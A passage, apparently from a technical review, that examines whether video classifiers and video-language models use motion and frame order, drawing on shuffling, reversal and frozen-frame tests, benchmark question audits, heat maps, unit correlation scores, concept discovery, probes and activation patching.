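Kumar and Giese address the second question because they trained their networks only on ordinary videos of the five exercises. In the table, "dots" refers to their clips of flickering dots. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

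| | Ordinary | Noise | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| MViTv2 | 100% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| SlowFast | 90.9% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| I3D | 94.7% | 33.7% | 23.0% |
| E2S-X3D | 99.7% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Kumar and Giese's network | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| Its optical-flow pathway alone | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

MViTv2 made no errors on ordinary videos and was close to guessing on the noise clips. Noise is unlike anything in its training set and may disrupt the network's first layers before they can extract any movement, so this result does not show that it had learned nothing about movement. Networks that receive optical flow largely avoid this problem. The noise moves according to the flow of the original video, so the flow computed from a noise clip should resemble the flow computed from the original.

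The form of the clip can greatly affect a model's score, as one of Kumar and Giese's experiments shows. Their network has a filter that weakens any motion that disagrees with the motion around it, such as flickering dots. Removing the filter cut accuracy on the dot clips from 64.3% to 33.5%, although the network still had a flow pathway and scored 60.7% on the noise clips. It could evidently still recognise the exercises from movement, but the flicker in the dot clips prevented it from doing so there. A high score on such clips is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the movement, but a score near chance is only weak evidence that it has not.

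The human scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Kumar and Giese chose clips for the human test that were neither too easy nor too hard, and the participants may have improved as they saw more clips during the test, which the networks could not do. Still, the participants managed with only four labelled examples of each exercise.

Even for these exercises, a model can reach high accuracy on ordinary videos without using movement. Kumar and Giese averaged features from DINOv3, a recent image model, over the frames of each video and trained a simple classifier on the averages. The classifier reached 80.7% accuracy.

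## Freezing, shuffling and reversing the frames

A classifier that averages its frames, like the one Kumar and Giese built on DINOv3, can't use their order, but most video models could. An easy way to test whether a particular model does is to put the frames of ordinary test videos in the wrong order and measure how far accuracy falls. This doesn't require cutting people out of the frames or finding videos of mimes on YouTube, and it leaves the scene and the person fully visible.

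Researchers have done this in several ways, which support different conclusions.

| Change | What the clip keeps | What a drop in accuracy can show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle at test time only | Every frame | The trained model's answers depend on the order |
| Shuffle in training and testing | Every frame | This kind of network does better on the task when it has the order |
| Reverse at test time | Every frame, next to the same neighbours | The answers depend on the direction of time |
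| Repeat a single frame, as in the SCUFO clips | One still view | The answers depend on having more than one frame |

The first two are easy to mix up. Suppose a network scores A on ordinary clips and S on shuffled ones, and a copy that trained on shuffled clips scores R on shuffled clips. Then:

- A − S = how much the trained network's accuracy depends on the order
- A − R = how much the order helps this kind of network with this task

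Feng, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Are you Struggling?*, measured both. They used 10-second clips from head-mounted cameras of people assembling pipes, pitching a tent or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and trained networks to judge whether the person was struggling. When they shuffled the 128 frames at test time only, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Networks trained and tested on shuffled frames did much better, so unordered frames do contain some evidence of struggling. These networks still did not do as well as those given the correct order, but A − R was clearly smaller than A − S.

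They then repeated one frame to fill the whole input. Training on single frames helped only a little here, and accuracy stayed well below its ordinary level. So an unordered set of frames contains useful information that one frame doesn't. Some of it may come from the extra stills, one of which might show a dropped pipe. But some may come from comparing frames, because a pipe that appears in three different positions has moved, whatever the order. A model that is unaffected by shuffling may therefore still use some information about motion.

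### Order matters little on Kinetics and a lot on Something-Something

*VidConv* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) tested five trained models on ordinary, reversed and shuffled frames. ViC-S, the paper's own network, first processes each frame separately, then arranges the frames' features in a grid and treats the grid as one large picture. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Kinetics-400, ordinary | Reversed | Shuffled | Something-Something V2, ordinary | Reversed | Shuffled |
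|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViC-S | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 64.4 | 25.4 | 40.2 |
| TSM | 71.8 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 19.2 | 25.0 |
| TimeSformer | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 59.5 | 28.9 | 46.0 |
| UniFormer | 80.8 | 80.4 | 76.9 | 67.7 | 23.7 | 16.0 |
| Swin-B | 80.6 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 69.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

On Kinetics-400, shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 3.9 points for UniFormer and 3.0 for Swin-B, but barely affected ViC-S and TimeSformer. On Something-Something V2, the losses ranged from 13.5 points for TimeSformer to 51.7 for UniFormer. All five designs can evidently learn to depend on frame order, but training on Kinetics hardly required it. Optical flow works better than ordinary frames on some datasets, which Sevilla-Lara and colleagues similarly attribute to the mix of categories in those datasets, not to the importance of motion in general.

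Reversing the frames lowered the accuracy of UniFormer and Swin-B on Kinetics by only 0.4 points each, so their larger drops under shuffling may not mean that they use the order of events. Reversal leaves each frame beside its old neighbours, which keeps movement smooth, while shuffling breaks it up. The two models may rely on short-range movement that looks much the same backwards, or the jumbled frames may simply disrupt them. Their standard settings also use more frames per clip (16 for UniFormer and 32 for Swin-B, against 9 for ViC-S and 8 for TimeSformer). The frames ViC-S receives from Kinetics are about half a second apart, so its ordinary input is already jerky and shuffling has little smooth movement to destroy.

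Reversed scores on Something-Something need a different interpretation because reversing a clip can change its correct label. A clip of somebody opening a box shows somebody closing it when played backwards, and the dataset has labels for both. A model that answers "closing" has described the reversed clip correctly but is marked wrong. ViC-S, TSM and TimeSformer all scored lower on reversed clips than on shuffled ones, as one would expect if they followed the direction of time well enough for the reversal to change their answers. It would be useful to know how many of their errors named the opposite action.

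Letting frames interact can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to their order. A smaller version of ViC that only pooled its frames scored 72.2% on Kinetics and 39.8% on Something-Something. With the grid and an extra component for comparing frames, it scored 74.5% and 60.4%. The 2.3-point gain on Kinetics probably doesn't come from order, since ViC-S lost only 0.1 points there without frame order. The network may benefit from comparing the frames as an unordered set, or just from the extra computation.

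### Unfamiliar clips

UniFormer's 16.0% on shuffled Something-Something clips is surprisingly low, since the still frames contain enough information for the small ViC network to score 39.8% on the same dataset without comparing frames. UniFormer may never have learned the static cues, because movement worked better in training, or the shuffling may have created false movement that suggested other actions. In either case, the drop of 51.7 points doesn't mean that 51.7% of the clips are impossible to classify without the order.

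Repeating one frame removes the motion from a clip, but it also gives the network a run of identical frames, which are rare in the ordinary video it was trained on. The drop in accuracy combines the two effects and so overstates how much the network had used motion. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tried to correct for this kind of problem when analyzing models such as C3D, an early 3D convolutional network.

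Their first remedy is a generator, a second network that turns a reduced set of frames into input the classifier can process like an ordinary clip. The generator is "class-agnostic", meaning that it isn't given the action label, because with the label it could add the right movement and reveal the action to the classifier.

Their other remedy is a frame selector, which chooses the frames to keep without relying on motion. If the frame is chosen arbitrarily, accuracy may fall only because that frame is a poor one, even though a better frame from the same video would have been enough to recognize the action.

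With simpler baselines, motion appeared to account for 25% on UCF101 and 15% on Kinetics. The generator and selector reduced Huang and colleagues' estimates to 6% and 5%, so about three quarters of the apparent effect on UCF101 and two thirds on Kinetics had some other cause. The 6% estimate is close to the 4 points that TSM gained on UCF101 by passing information between frames.

The corrected figures have two limits. A selector has to search the video to find a good frame, so a small remaining effect doesn't mean that any frame would be enough. The estimates are also for models from 2018 or earlier, and a network that had learned more from movement might lose more accuracy without it, even on the same videos.

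### Order and movement are different things

Shuffling a whole clip destroys both the movement between neighbouring frames and the order of events. Shuffling only part of it can help separate their effects. Parmar and Morris (2021), in *Win-Fail Action Recognition*, collected 817 pairs of successful and failed attempts at stunts, trick shots and party games. Their network received two clips and classified each attempt as a success or a failure. With four possible answers, guessing would score 25%. The network used 16 frames from each clip, and the clips last 3.3 seconds on average.

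| Frames shuffled at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.78% |
| First five | 74.16% |
| Middle five | 74.26% |
| Last five | 72.42% |
| All 16 | 61.19% |

Shuffling five consecutive frames, about a second of video, lowered the score by at most 2.4 points, while shuffling all the frames lowered it by 13.6. This suggests that the network depended more on the rough order of events, such as a ball leaving a hand and later landing in a cup, than on fine movement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the partial shuffles left 11 frames untouched. It would be fairer to shuffle within all three thirds of the clip at once.

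Even the fully shuffled score is far above 25%. In a related experiment, Parmar and Morris trained two networks on the same fixed image features. One averaged the frames and scored 61.76%, and the other, an LSTM that processes them in sequence, scored 68.88%. Using the order therefore added about 7 points, roughly half of the drop from test-time shuffling. The features differed between the experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it goes in the same direction as the results on struggling.

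Some kinds of dynamic information depend little on frame order. *VITATECS* (2023), a test for video-language models, distinguishes six temporal concepts, including direction, intensity and sequence. Speeding up a video makes movements faster without changing the order of the frames. The video-language model that Kim and colleagues tested usually gave the same answer for a clip and a re-timed copy. A shuffling test would not have revealed this weakness.

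### Benchmarks that models can pass with shuffled frames

Video-language models often do nearly as well with their frames in the wrong order. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) shuffled the frames for the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision on nine question-answering benchmarks. Both models kept more than 82% of their ordinary accuracy on every benchmark. They kept about 99% on EgoSchema, a test of long first-person videos, and their scores went up slightly on LongVideoBench. They kept the least on TVBench (83% to 84%) and TempCompass (about 86%), which are both meant to test temporal understanding. The larger model was about as insensitive to frame order as the smaller one.

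The share of accuracy a model keeps can be misleading, because it includes what the model would get by guessing. On TemporalBench, where each question has two options and guessing would score 50%, the smaller model scored 60.5% and kept 97% of that, or about 58.8%. Its advantage over guessing fell from 10.5 points to 8.8, so it kept about 84% of that advantage. A model will therefore tend to look insensitive to order on benchmarks where it scores poorly.

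One explanation for these results is that many of the questions don't need the order. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sorted the questions in seven benchmarks according to how GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered them:

- Answerable without video: both models are right from the text alone.
- Semantic: both models are right on the ordered frames and on two shuffled versions.
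- Temporal: at least one model is right on the ordered frames and wrong after shuffling.
- Other: everything else.

A question about the speed on a car's dashboard is semantic, while one about the order in which a video introduces five craft projects is temporal. Across the benchmarks, 9% to 35% of questions were answerable without video, 21% to 38% were semantic, and only 9% to 23% were temporal. Temporal questions made up about 15% of all 32,396 questions.

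These shares are rough, because models also change their answers by chance. Suppose neither model can answer a four-option question, so each makes a new random guess every time. Each model has a 19% chance (1/4 × 3/4) of being right on the ordered frames and wrong on a shuffled version. The chance that at least one of them does this is 34%, and the question would then count as temporal even if it had nothing to do with time. Running the models twice on the ordered frames would show how often their answers change by chance. A question that does require the order but is too hard for both models is counted as "other".

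The temporal groups can also be too small to compare models. EgoSchema has only 45 temporal questions. Qwen2-VL scored higher than LLaVA-Video on the benchmark overall but lower on those questions (37.8% against 46.7%). Feng, Lai and colleagues take this difference of four questions as a sign that Qwen2-VL has weaker temporal understanding.

### Is the fault in the questions or in the model?

If a model keeps its accuracy on shuffled frames, the questions may not need the order, or the model may be unable to use it. Testing several models on the same questions can help to distinguish these cases. Lee, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Understanding for Video Question Answering via Decoupling Spatial-Temporal Modeling*, did this with earlier video-language models on AGQA, a benchmark whose questions combine spatial and temporal information. When they shuffled the frames,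 one model's accuracy fell from 51.27% to 47.73%, while another's stayed at about 49%. The order therefore seems useful for some of the questions, and the second model didn't use it.

On other benchmarks, the problem is more clearly with the questions. On ActivityNet-QA, Lee and colleagues ran an image-language model on separate frames and averaged its answers. It scored 46.7%, ahead of two video-language models at 38.9% and 37.4%.

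*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) compares specialist video classifiers with video-language models on the same clips of facial expressions. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the emotions in each dataset. The first two models are the specialists.

| Model | MAFW, ordered | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, ordered | DFEW, shuffled |
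|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.565 | 0.480 |
| HiCMAE | 0.399 | 0.335 | 0.573 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.274 | 0.262 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.376 | 0.363 | 0.601 | 0.578 |

The specialists lost about 15% to 16% of their scores, while the three video-language models lost less than 5%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the architecture of these models leads them to treat a video as a "bag of frames".

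The cause of this insensitivity is unclear. The experiments usually sampled about one frame per second, and the brief expressions that interest the researchers last a quarter to half a second, so the models couldn't have followed them even with the frames in order. The task also probably depends less on frame order than the specialists' drops in score suggest. On DFEW, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with shuffled frames than either specialist did with ordered ones. The specialists had trained on ordered clips from these datasets, so part of their drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Retraining them on shuffled clips would show how much.

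### Changing the order so that the answer changes

Shuffling the frames of a Kinetics clip doesn't change the correct label, so a model that doesn't use their order keeps its accuracy. Ahn and colleagues also ran a test in which the correct answer changes. They showed videos of everyday activities, each with three to six events, to three models from 2024 and gave them a list of the events to put in order. Then they rearranged the events in the video. In one example, somebody arranges stones for a campfire, lights the pine needles and looks at the ashes. With the first and last events swapped, GPT-4o still put the stones first and the ashes last.

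On one set of 534 videos, GPT-4o got the whole sequence right for 40.8% of the original videos and 2.1% of the rearranged ones. This drop is a sign that the model was insensitive to the rearrangement, because in 80% of the videos it got right before the change and wrong after it, it gave exactly the same sequence both times. The figure was 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When Ahn and colleagues joined four unrelated Kinetics clips, so that no familiar routine suggested an answer, GPT-4o listed all four actions in the right order 80% of the time. People scored 85%, and the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model scored 23%. With eight clips, GPT-4o dropped to 52% and people to 80%. These actions are probably easier to recognise than the steps of making a campfire, and there is an abrupt cut between them. Still, it seems GPT-4o could often follow the order but relied on the usual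 routine when there was one, much as a classifier may recognise singing and still answer "baseball".

However, a model could get a perfect score on the joined clips without understanding movement. It could name each action from a still and list the names in the order the stills appear.

### Removing the decisive moment

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 questions that depend on a brief event, such as a ball changing direction. Annotators rejected any question that somebody could answer without seeing the key moment. In a sample of 300 questions, 88% of the events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models scored 39.6%, while people scored 84.3% on a sample of 200 questions.

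Liu and colleagues tested three open models of about 30 billion parameters each on all the videos with the frames shuffled. For the 300 sampled questions, they also removed the frames that showed the decisive event.

| Model | Ordered → shuffled (1,000 questions) | Ordered → event removed (300 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3% → 19.4% | 30.7% → 15.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 17.8% → 15.4% | 20.7% → 13.0% |
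| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% → 19.2% | 25.3% → 14.7% |

Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points, so newer video-language models are sometimes sensitive to frame order. These losses are sizeable given how low the models' accuracy already was, and Qwen lost 29% of its accuracy. Removing the frames that show the event lowered accuracy by about 15, 8 and 11 points, so having the decisive frames mattered more for these models than having the frames in order. However, the question sets differ, and removing frames also leaves a gap in the video. Removing the same number of frames from elsewhere would show how much of the loss comes from the gap.

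The effect of shuffling depended on the type of question. On questions about whether something briefly happened, all three models did slightly better with shuffled frames, but their accuracy fell by more than half when the event was missing. Ignoring the order is reasonable for such questions, since one frame of a falling cup may be enough to show that it fell.

Shuffling lowered all three models' accuracy by 1.6 to 8.4 points on questions about how an event unfolded, such as which way a ball went. Accuracy on counting questions fell further in two of the models, from 21.4% to 11.0% for Qwen and from 17.2% to 8.1% for Gemma. But two jumps may look like five when their frames are scattered through a video, and a person would probably miscount them too. The drop shows that frame order affected the models' counts, but not that the models understood what a jump is. Even with the frames in order,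 both gave the wrong count about four times out of five.

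## What heat maps, probes and internal units show

Edited or shuffled videos can show what a model's answer depends on, but not how the model arrives at it. To study that process inside the model, some methods mark the pixels that contributed to an answer, some sort the network's units by what they respond to, and others change the internal activity and record the effect on the answer.

### Which pixels get the credit

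Heat maps are the easiest of these methods to over-interpret. A class activation map is computed from a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid of numbers covering the frame. One channel might have high values wherever there is water. Grad-CAM, a common version, weights each channel by how much the score for "swimming" would rise if the channel's values rose. It then adds up the weighted grids and enlarges the result to the size of the frame.

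Integrated gradients work on the pixels themselves. The method fades the clip in from a blank one in small steps and measures at each step how strongly each pixel affects the score:

credit for a pixel = (its value − its value in the blank clip) × its average effect on the score along the way

The credits for all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's scores for the real clip and the blank one.

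Both methods give a location. A bright spot on a swimmer's arm could mean that the model uses the arm's colour, its outline or its movement across frames, because the same pixels contain all three.

Several papers had used Grad-CAM heat maps as evidence of background bias, so Chung and colleagues checked whether such maps measure it. They scored TSN's maps with the "pointing game", which counts how often a map's brightest point falls on the person. Across action classes, this score correlated at 0.90 with the share of the frame that the person filled. It was not strongly related to Swap Human Accuracy, the share of correct answers after a background swap. Swap Human Accuracy correlated at only 0.41 with the person's size.

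The 0.90 isn't surprising, because if a person fills 40% of the frame, a random point would land on them 40% of the time. Subtracting that chance rate would make the score fairer, but it still wouldn't measure whether the model uses movement. TSN never compares frames, so even if its maps centred on the person in every clip, it could only be using how the person looks.

A correct model and an incorrect one can also highlight the same pixels. Fioresi and colleagues drew integrated-gradients maps of a baseball throw from HMDB51 for Swin-T with and without their debiasing. Both maps centre on the player, but only the debiased model classifies the action correctly. The researchers suspect that the other model relied on the baseball uniform, but the map can't confirm this because the uniform and the throwing arm occupy the same pixels. In their other example, a kick filmed from an angle typical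 of fencing, the suspected cue is the camera angle, which doesn't correspond to any particular pixels. A model with a planted shortcut gives a stricter test of such maps, because the cue it relies on is known in advance.

Attention weights in video-language models can also mislead about which frames matter. They control how much each frame contributes as the model produces its answer, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, found that the frame with the most attention tends to be in the same position whatever the video shows. In their examples, it is the first frame for Video-LLaVA and the seventh for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. When they replaced that frame with a black one, most of the attention stayed on that position.

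They also hid single frames from the language-model part of LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Hiding the favoured frame raised accuracy on a test of false descriptions from 27.1% to 29.3%, while hiding a random frame lowered it to 26.6%. The differences are small, but if the favoured frame had usually contained the decisive evidence, hiding it should have lowered accuracy.

### Sorting units by what changes their activity

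Another approach is to examine what each part of a network responds to. Kowal, Siam and colleagues developed a way to do this for static and dynamic information in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), and extended it in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022). They treat each channel as a unit and average it over all positions and frames to get one number per clip.

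They make two kinds of pairs. In a dynamic pair, both clips show the same video, but in two different artistic styles. This changes colour, brightness and texture and keeps the movement. In a static pair, both clips have the same style, but one has its frames shuffled. For each unit, they then calculate the correlation between its activity on the first clip of each pair (z₁) and on the second (z₂):

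s = Cov(z₁, z₂) / √(Var(z₁) × Var(z₂))

A unit that responds to blue water, for example, should have nearly the same activity after shuffling but not after a change of style that turns the pool orange. Kowal and colleagues count a correlation above 0.5 as high, which gives four types of unit:

| | High correlation after shuffling | Low correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation after restyling | Joint | Dynamic |
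| Low correlation after restyling | Static | Residual |

They also calculate a score for a whole layer. If S is the average correlation over the layer's units, the static share is

e^S(static) / (e^S(static) + e^S(dynamic) + e^S(identical))

and the dynamic share has e^S(dynamic) on top. S(identical) comes from pairing each clip with itself and is always 1. (The published formula adds up the correlations, but identical pairs can only give 1 if S is an average.)

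These shares fall in a narrow range, which makes networks look more alike than they are. Even a layer that neither edit affected would have a static share and a dynamic share of only 33% each. Because S(identical) is known, the published shares are enough to calculate the average correlations. The table gives these correlations for the last layer of each of SlowFast's two pathways, which were trained as separate networks. SlowOnly takes 8 widely spaced frames, and FastOnly takes 32 closely spaced ones.

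| Training data | SlowOnly, shuffled | SlowOnly, restyled | FastOnly, shuffled | FastOnly, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diving48 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Something-Something V2 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

After training on Kinetics, SlowOnly's activity was almost the same when the frames were shuffled. Only FastOnly trained on Something-Something was affected more by shuffling than by a change of style.

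Most of the other networks were also biased towards static information. The single-stream networks, including I3D and the transformers, had mainly static and joint units when trained on Kinetics. In the transformers, the dynamic share rose until about halfway through the network and then levelled off or fell slightly. The full SlowFast network captured more dynamic information because its fast pathway had a sizeable number of dynamic units and passed some of what they encoded to the slow pathway.

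### What the unit scores can support

The biggest problem with these scores is that they can count a response to shape as a response to motion. Changing the style leaves outlines mostly intact, so a unit that responds to the outline of a bicycle will have a high correlation in the dynamic pairs whether or not the bicycle moves. Its correlation will also be high after shuffling, so it counts as a joint unit although it encodes nothing dynamic. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this confound and doubt that anyone can remove it completely, because an object's motion also reveals its edges.

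C2D applies its filters to one frame at a time, so it can represent hardly any movement. Yet the researchers found that the 3D networks I3D and SlowOnly had about the same share of dynamic units as C2D. They conclude that these networks don't capture complex dynamics well. The result also implies that much of a network's "dynamic" share can come from something other than movement, most likely shape.

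They also conclude that Diving48 is less dynamic than its makers intended, and that Something-Something V2 is a better test of movement. The unit scores alone only weakly support this. Each row of the table used test clips from a different dataset, and the row for Kinetics models used clips from ActivityNet, which is similar to Kinetics. A correlation depends on how much the clips differ, and dives look alike, so small random changes in activity lower the Diving48 figures more. This might also explain why training on Diving48 produced many residual units.

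A separate experiment by Kowal and colleagues is more convincing. They trained and tested the two networks on shuffled frames, and both kept most of their accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics but lost more on Something-Something. This agrees with TSN's 71% accuracy on Diving48, which it reaches by averaging over still frames.

In I3D and SlowFast, the static and dynamic shares mostly settled in the first half of training on all three datasets. Researchers could therefore check for a bias toward static information before training ends, and training for longer is unlikely to remove it. However, the learning rate shrank during training, which slows every kind of change in the later stages.

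Other assumptions matter less. The method uses correlation in place of mutual information, a more general measure of the dependence between two quantities. This substitution is justified only if the activities follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The 0.5 threshold is also arbitrary, and a unit with correlations of 0.51 and 0.49 would count as a specialist even though the two values are nearly equal.

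The unit scores do seem to track something about a network's behaviour. Kowal and colleagues trained a 50-layer 3D network on Something-Something while repeatedly switching off the units that shuffling affected least. At one setting, dynamic units rose from 10.7% to 80.0% of the last layer, and ordinary accuracy barely changed (54.2% and 54.0%). Networks trained this way lost more accuracy than usual when the frames were shuffled, so they had become more dependent on order, a change that showed up in the unit scores but not in ordinary accuracy. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training also used shuffling to choose which units to switch off.

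None of this shows that a particular unit affects the answer. To test that, Kowal and colleagues set units in SlowFast's last layer to zero and measured the network's accuracy on Something-Something. Removing the 70% most dynamic units lowered accuracy by 5% more than removing as many static ones. This is direct evidence that the network uses the dynamic units, but the gap is modest for such a large change, and Something-Something is the dataset where a dependence on movement is least surprising.

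### Concepts found in a network and concepts built into it

"Static" and "dynamic" are broad categories chosen in advance. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024), the categories come from the model instead. The method has three steps:

- Within each video, group neighbouring parts of the model's internal activity that resemble each other. Each group is a region that can persist and move over several frames.
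- Cluster similar regions from different videos. Each cluster is a "concept", such as the container in clips of something falling into a container.
- Rank the concepts by how much masking them harms the model's output.

The ranking is the difficult part. Transformers have many attention heads that do overlapping work, so masking one concept at a time changes little. The researchers therefore mask a large random set of concepts at once and repeat this about 4,000 times. A concept's importance is

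(1/K) × the sum of the performance drops in the runs that masked it

where K is the number of runs. If performance tends to fall more when the container concept is in the masked set, that concept gets a higher score.

To check the ranking, they removed concepts from VideoMAE in order of importance. Average accuracy over the whole removal was 0.09 when the most important concepts were removed first and 0.63 when the least important were. The figures were 0.24 and 0.30 for a standard method that hides one concept at a time, applied to randomly cropped regions, so it barely separated important concepts from unimportant ones.

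For "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept covered the object until its release, then both the object and the container. The second most important covered only the container, and the third covered a fixed part of the picture. The first is encouraging because it follows the event. But a concept here is a highlighted region that people have named, and like a heat map, it doesn't show which property the model uses. The masking does show that activity in that region affects the model's answer.

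Removing up to 70% of the least important concepts raised accuracy on the target classes. On six classes of spilling and pouring, pruning a third of the attention heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4%. The importance ranking came from training videos and accuracy was measured on separate ones, so the gain isn't just overfitting. However, the pruned heads may be important for the other 168 classes.

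Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with concepts that don't occupy a compact region, which is its main weakness for studying scene shortcuts. It might find a basketball hoop but could miss the blue tint or the lighting of an indoor pool. They also tested action recognition only on Something-Something, where the scene is a poor cue to the action.

*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) presents MoTIF, which classifies videos using concepts named in advance, so there is no need to find them in the model. This design is called a concept bottleneck. A vision-language model first lists objects and actions from the training videos, such as "bow" and "shoot". MoTIF then divides each video into short windows and measures how well each window matches each name. It processes each concept's sequence of matches separately and passes the results to a simple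 classifier, so a concept's contribution to an answer is its activity multiplied by a weight.

This makes it easy to test whether the model uses a concept. Setting the most influential concept to zero changed the prediction on about 40% of HMDB51 videos, compared with 2.5% for a random concept. In one UCF101 video, somebody applies lipstick while sitting down, but MoTIF predicted "shaving beard" with the concept "barber chair" active. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction, which identifies the shortcut behind this error much more clearly than a heat map could.

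Knab and colleagues also tried to fix 30 errors by hand on each of two datasets. Changing up to four concepts corrected 83% of the errors on HMDB51 and 80% on Breakfast, a dataset of cooking videos. This shows that the concepts control the answer, but the right edits may be hard to find without already knowing the correct label.

The concept names can also be misleading. Some versions of MoTIF match the concepts to one representative frame per window, so "shoot" may become active because a still frame resembles pictures of archery. On real videos, MoTIF seldom needed to learn the order of the windows. Shuffling them lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on UCF101 and by about 3 on Something-Something. MoTIF can learn order, however. It scored 87.0% on artificial sequences that differed only in order, and shuffling reduced this to 21.1%, about chance.

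The design also lowers accuracy where movement matters most. With the video encoder left unchanged, MoTIF scored at most 41.9% on Something-Something. Fine-tuning the encoder raised one version from 37.3% to 44.8%, still far below the 76.8% of VideoMAE V2. MoTIF's explanations also don't show how VideoMAE V2, or any other classifier, reaches its answers.

### Testing whether encoded information is used

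Probes work on any model, but they show only what it encodes. They also need a control, because a probe with enough capacity can find patterns in noise. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of text models, retrained its probes on shuffled labels to measure how much accuracy came from the probes' own capacity. The original probes distinguished short from long time horizons with at least 98.8% accuracy, and none of that came from their capacity, so the models did encode the information, whether or not they used it. Likewise, a scene probe on a debiased model can show whether the model still encodes the scene, but not whether it uses the scene to recognize actions.

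Activation patching tests for use by replacing part of a model's internal activity with activity from another input. For the singer on the baseball field, it could work like this:

1. Run the model on a clip of the singer on a stage and store the internal activity.
2. Run it on the same singer pasted onto the baseball field, and record the score for "singing".
3. Run the baseball clip again, but at one layer and position, substitute the stored activity from the stage clip.

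*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies patching to models that control robots, measures the effect as

effect = score with the substituted activity − score without it

If patching in background activity from another run raises the score for "singing", the original background activity had been lowering it. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give. Patching is also less likely to disrupt the model than setting units to zero, because the substituted activity comes from a real run. But every layer and position tested needs another run, and a small effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the information, since it may also travel by another route.

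*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched image transformers that count objects. In early layers, inserting the activity of a second object into a run with one object changed the answer from one to two. This no longer worked in the middle layers, but replacing the activity at the position of the first object, which was present in both images, changed the answer from two to one. By that stage, the activity at one object's position apparently contained information about the whole image.

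This is another reason to be careful with class activation maps, which use late layers. If something similar happens in action classifiers, a bright spot on the swimmer could reflect information about the pool that earlier layers moved there.

For video, *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) combined two of these steps on a 12-layer transformer. It compared the model's activity on pairs of videos with different outcomes, such as a strike or a miss, to locate a signal for the outcome. Then it used patching to find what the attention layers and the other layers contribute. The comparison shows only that the model encodes the outcome, so the claim about what the layers do depends on the patching.

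### Do video-language models have temporal evidence that they ignore?

Kim and colleagues tested a model that encoded relative speed but answered questions about it no better than chance. In *SPOD*, Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that video-language models generally encode temporal evidence but suppress it when answering.

They found that frames near scene changes stand out in the models' middle layers, and that a few directions account for most of the change in activity from one frame to the next. Their method, SPOD, splits the activity in the final layer into three parts: one along these directions of change, one along the main remaining directions in the activity for the text, and the remainder. SPOD multiplies the first part by 1.2 and the second by 0.5, leaves the third unchanged, and requires no retraining.

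This raised the overall scores of three models with about 7 billion parameters by 8 to 13 points on VidHalluc, which tests models for false answers about videos. The table shows how the two changes contributed to Qwen2.5-VL's scores on questions about scene changes and scene order.

| Change | Scene changes | Order of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Strengthen the "temporal" part | 63.3 | 61.7 |
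| Weaken the "text" part | 61.5 | 59.8 |
| Both | 67.4 | 68.2 |

Since the models' weights and the videos stayed the same, the models' internal activity must already have contained something that could improve the answers. It is less clear whether this was temporal evidence. A cut from a kitchen to a street changes the internal activity greatly, but two stills are enough to detect the cut. The "temporal" part may therefore contain much static information about what is new in each frame.

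Some of the gain may also come from the models agreeing less often with what a question suggests. That alone could raise scores on deliberately misleading questions, and VideoLLaMA2's score on such questions from another benchmark rose from 46.1% to 86.3%. Rescaling randomly chosen directions for comparison, and measuring the gain separately on questions about movement within a scene, would help show where the gain comes from.

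Studies with probes disagree about where temporal information is lost. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. Accuracy was 73.1% at the vision encoder and 53.0% late in the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. The study attributes the loss mainly to the language model. But the two probes received their input in different forms, and a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

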